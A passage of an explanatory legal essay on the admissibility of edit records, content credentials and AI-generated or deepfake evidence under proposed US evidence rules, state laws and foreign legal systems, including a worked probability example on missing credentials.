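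A typed entry can still be admissible. Under Rule 803(6), a company or laboratory can offer records that people with knowledge made at about the time of the event, as a regular part of their work, unless the other side shows that the records are untrustworthy. The rule might cover the entries of a newsroom that describes every cut, but it would not cover a single description that an editor typed the day before a trial. If the newsroom is a party to the case, its opponent can normally use the newsroom's descriptions against it without needing a hearsay exception.

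Prosecutors face a further obstacle when a police editor typed the description for use at trial. The defendant has a constitutional right to confront witnesses, and in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) the Supreme Court limited the use of an absent analyst's statements in another expert's testimony. Furman reports that most lower courts seem to read the decision as preventing an expert even from relying on such statements. Testimony from an examiner who simply repeats the editor's notes may therefore not be enough, and the prosecution should expect to call the editor.

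### Proposed Rule 707

The committee has spent three years considering whether AI requires new rules. Under proposed Rule 707, output that a party acknowledges is AI-generated and offers without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability standards that Rule 702 sets for experts.

As of December 2026, the proposal is not in force and has no clear path to adoption. Its public comment period ended on 16 February, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings. On 7 May, the committee revised the rule and postponed deciding whether to send it forward until experts had advised on it in the autumn. Its parent committee took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

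The experts met in October, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even in May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of the rule more than three years from taking effect. The Texas Law Review essay gives December 2029 as the earliest date it could take effect.

The first draft of the rule covered "machine-generated evidence", except the output of simple scientific instruments, and might well have included an edit list produced by an editing program. The new draft covers only products of artificial intelligence, so it would not apply to an ordinary log of cuts. It could apply to an AI detector's result on a disputed phrase. It could also apply to an AI-enhanced video like the one in the Puloka case, if a party offered it without an expert and the judge considered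 it equivalent to expert opinion.

If the rule covers the evidence, the draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system works, though good validation tests might be enough in exceptional cases. The committee also wants judges to ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An edit list with the model's version, settings and random seed would help answer those questions, but the entry c2pa.enhanced alone would not.

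Before the October meeting, Lawyers for Civil Justice asked in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether the opposing party can properly test AI evidence at trial if there is no expert to cross-examine. The same question applies to an edit list admitted on a certificate, because the defence has no expert to ask why the manifest contains no entry for a plug-in.

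### Draft Rule 901(c)

The committee is also keeping a rule on deepfakes in reserve. Draft Rule 901(c) would apply when a party alleges that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item. It has two steps:

1. The challenger presents enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated the item. A bare allegation fails.
2. The party offering the item then has to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

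The second step is harder to satisfy than ordinary authentication. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge will not normally be enough, since a person can honestly mistake a good fake for the real thing. A certificate under Rule 902 would not exempt evidence from the test.

If the AI phrase were back in the interview and the editing program had recorded it at seconds 285 to 289, the defence could probably meet the first step by showing the judge the edit list. The detective's testimony might then not be enough to get the exhibit admitted, but the phone's original recording could be, at least for the rest of the interview. If the program had recorded nothing about the phrase, the defence would have to find it by other means. The draft therefore gives a dishonest party some reason to prefer software that keeps poor records.

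The same draft would not cover the 15-second cut, because an editor can remove an answer without generative AI. According to *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, a version that the committee considered in November 2024 covered "potentially fabricated or altered electronic evidence". The current text is narrower, so judges would have to address misleading cuts through Rule 106 and their general power to exclude unfairly prejudicial evidence.

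Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, has suggested eight facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, lists them and notes that most concern a file's history, not its appearance or sound. An edit record would bear on them unevenly:

| Possible sign of fabrication | What an edit record could add |
|---|---|
| Missing or unusual metadata | The manifest itself, if the file still has one |
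| Inconsistent timestamps | A trusted time for the signature |
| Unexplained edits or compression artefacts | An entry for the cut or conversion |
| No native file, only a version derived from it | A hash that identifies the source |
| Gaps in the chain of custody | Dates of signing, but not who held the file |
| Glitches in the sound or its synchronisation | A cut or change of speed at the same point |
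| Known use of generative AI by the party offering the file | An AI source type, if the program recorded it |
| Independent evidence that contradicts the item | Usually nothing |

A vague entry could hurt the prosecution's case more than it helps. A judge might treat a c2pa.edited entry with no position or description as an admission of an unexplained edit.

The committee has not adopted the rule because it sees little evidence of a problem. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal judges in January 2026 and received 931 responses, a 45% response rate. Only 15 respondents had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026). Starling Lab's *This Isn’t Our First Rodeo* (2026) reports that five of those 15 thought the judiciary should consider changing the rules.

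The survey counts challenges, so it misses fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to a federal indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and a court sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings, but the case shows that a fabrication can lead to an indictment before anyone tests it. It would have been sensible to request the native files and their histories early on.

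Some critics wanted the committee to act sooner. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, the retired judge Paul Grimm, who wrote the *Lorraine* decision, said that the ability to make such convincing fakes had never been so widespread. The law professor Rebecca Delfino proposed that judges rather than juries decide whether a recording is authentic. Under her proposal, an edit list would matter mainly at a pretrial hearing, where a judge has more time to hear a technical explanation.

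### State courts

States can move faster than the federal committee, and some have made lawyers responsible for checking evidence. Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it. A lawyer who should have known that an exhibit was false or artificially manipulated breaks the rule by offering it without disclosing that. The Act does not mention content credentials, but a lawyer who never opened the interview's edit list, which records an AI phrase, would have trouble claiming diligence.

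Connecticut courts similarly require lawyers and people representing themselves to independently check any evidence that generative AI produced, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. A judge can end the case of a party who ignores the requirement.

The best-known deepfake exhibit also comes from a state court case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California. Plaintiffs without a lawyer submitted a video of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed the flat voice and repetitive facial movements, concluded that the video was a deepfake, and dismissed the case in September 2025. The existing rules were sufficient, but partly because the fake was poor. Judges can't count on later fakes having such obvious flaws, and a party trying to deceive a court is unlikely to leave an AI generator's credential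 attached.

### Other legal systems

English criminal courts have asked about a recording's history for decades. In *R v Robson* (1972), the judge required initial evidence of where the tapes came from and what happened to them until they were produced in court. A content credential could supply part of that history, and a witness could cover the periods with no signed record. In civil cases, a party that receives a recording through disclosure normally accepts its authenticity unless it gives notice that it wants proof.

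England and Wales also have an unusually clear rule, section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, for machine-generated statements that depend on information supplied by a person. The party relying on such a statement must prove that the information was accurate. This requirement would apply to a description typed by an assistant, but probably not to an automatic record of a cut.

Courts in England and Wales have long presumed that computers work properly unless someone produces evidence otherwise. That presumption would help a party who offered an edit list, perhaps more than it should. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, after faulty accounting software contributed to the wrongful convictions of people who ran Post Office branches. It is unconfirmed whether the government has since changed the presumption.

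In the European Union, national law mostly decides what evidence a court may consider, but the eIDAS Regulation gives certain signatures special weight. If an organisation applies a "qualified" electronic seal, which requires a certificate from an officially supervised provider, courts presume that the data are intact and come from the stated source. They also presume that the date and time on a qualified time-stamp are accurate. An ordinary C2PA certificate does not qualify just because it is on C2PA's trust list. Even a qualified seal would support only the integrity and origin of the edit list, so the other side could still argue that the list was incomplete.

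The International Criminal Court has no close equivalent of the American rules. Its judges may freely assess evidence, considering its relevance, its value as proof and any unfairness it might cause. Their 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli relied on videos of killings, some from social media. Platforms would normally have stripped any credential from such videos, so a strict requirement for signed histories would shut out some of the court's most important evidence.

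The nearest known precedent for signed capture is a 2018 trial in a military court in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court convicted two militia commanders, and the evidence included photographs from the eyeWitness app. The photographs were original captures with a protected history, so the judges did not have to interpret a list of edits.

Canada's Evidence Act lets a party satisfy the original-document rule by proving the integrity of the system that recorded or stored an electronic document. This option would suit a police archive better than a loose file with a manifest. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) reports that the council updated its advice to federally appointed judges in October to help them deal with AI tools and deepfakes.

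### What a missing credential should mean

The main argument for signed histories is that it may be impossible to identify fakes by looking at them. Brinsa reports that Shira Anderson of OpenAI said at the committee's October meeting that she did not expect any future scientific method to detect AI images. Anderson works with C2PA, so she has a professional interest in provenance, but OpenAI has little to gain from telling judges that its products can defeat detectors.

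If she is right, a phone's signed original could save a lot of money in a contested case. The parties could compare the exhibit with a file whose hash matches, instead of paying two experts to argue over whether the pixels were altered. The original would also help counter the "liar's dividend", the advantage a dishonest party gains by dismissing genuine recordings as possible deepfakes.

The savings would be smaller in ordinary cases, because Rule 901(a) already requires little. According to Starling Lab's summary of a talk by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, she argues that existing rules can handle deepfakes and that judges have rejected baseless deepfake claims. Furman's report cites a case in which an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages, because nothing connected the demonstration to the evidence at issue.

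Pfefferkorn also worries about people who cannot afford the right equipment. She contrasts C2PA cameras that cost $9,000 with ordinary smartphones, and fears that jurors will trust the cameras' owners more. Lawyers could encourage jurors to doubt any recording without a credential, an outcome she calls the "Reverse CSI Effect". Google's Pixel 10 has narrowed the gap between smartphones and these cameras for photographs but not, as far as is known, for video. If a bystander uses a five-year-old phone to film an assault, the video will probably have no credential.

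Some people also have good reasons to avoid credentials. Masnick (2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to send journalists footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. She entered her name, email address and country when she set up her C2PA-enabled software, and she risks exposure even though she has not used AI. If courts treated unsigned files as suspicious, sources like her could protect their identity only by making their footage less credible.

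How suspicious a missing credential should be depends on how often genuine recordings lack one. Let g be the share of genuine recordings without a credential and f the share of fakes without one. The absence changes the odds that a recording is fake as follows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × f ÷ g

A missing credential makes a recording much more likely to be fake only if genuine recordings from its supposed source usually have one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a recording has a 1% chance of being fake before anyone checks for a credential. If 98% of genuine recordings and 99.5% of fakes lack one, its absence raises that chance to only about 1.02%. If the recording supposedly came straight from a camera that signs nearly everything, so that only 5% of its genuine files lack a credential, compared with 95% of fakes, the chance rises to about 16%. Most recordings today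 are much closer to the first case.

A judge should therefore ask for evidence about the particular device, its settings and the route the file took before letting a lawyer argue that a missing credential means anything. US courts can already insist on this. Furman cites *Lee v. City of Troy*, in which a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel had suggested, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

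Judges should be equally careful when a credential is present. In a 2026 security study, Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence for now. Under the rules of evidence, a judge can follow that advice and still admit an edit list as one piece of support, which the other side can challenge. For the shortened interview, a reasonable judge might accept the entry for the 15-second cut as grounds for ordering the prosecution to produce the original, but not accept the lack of a second entry as proof that there was only one cut.
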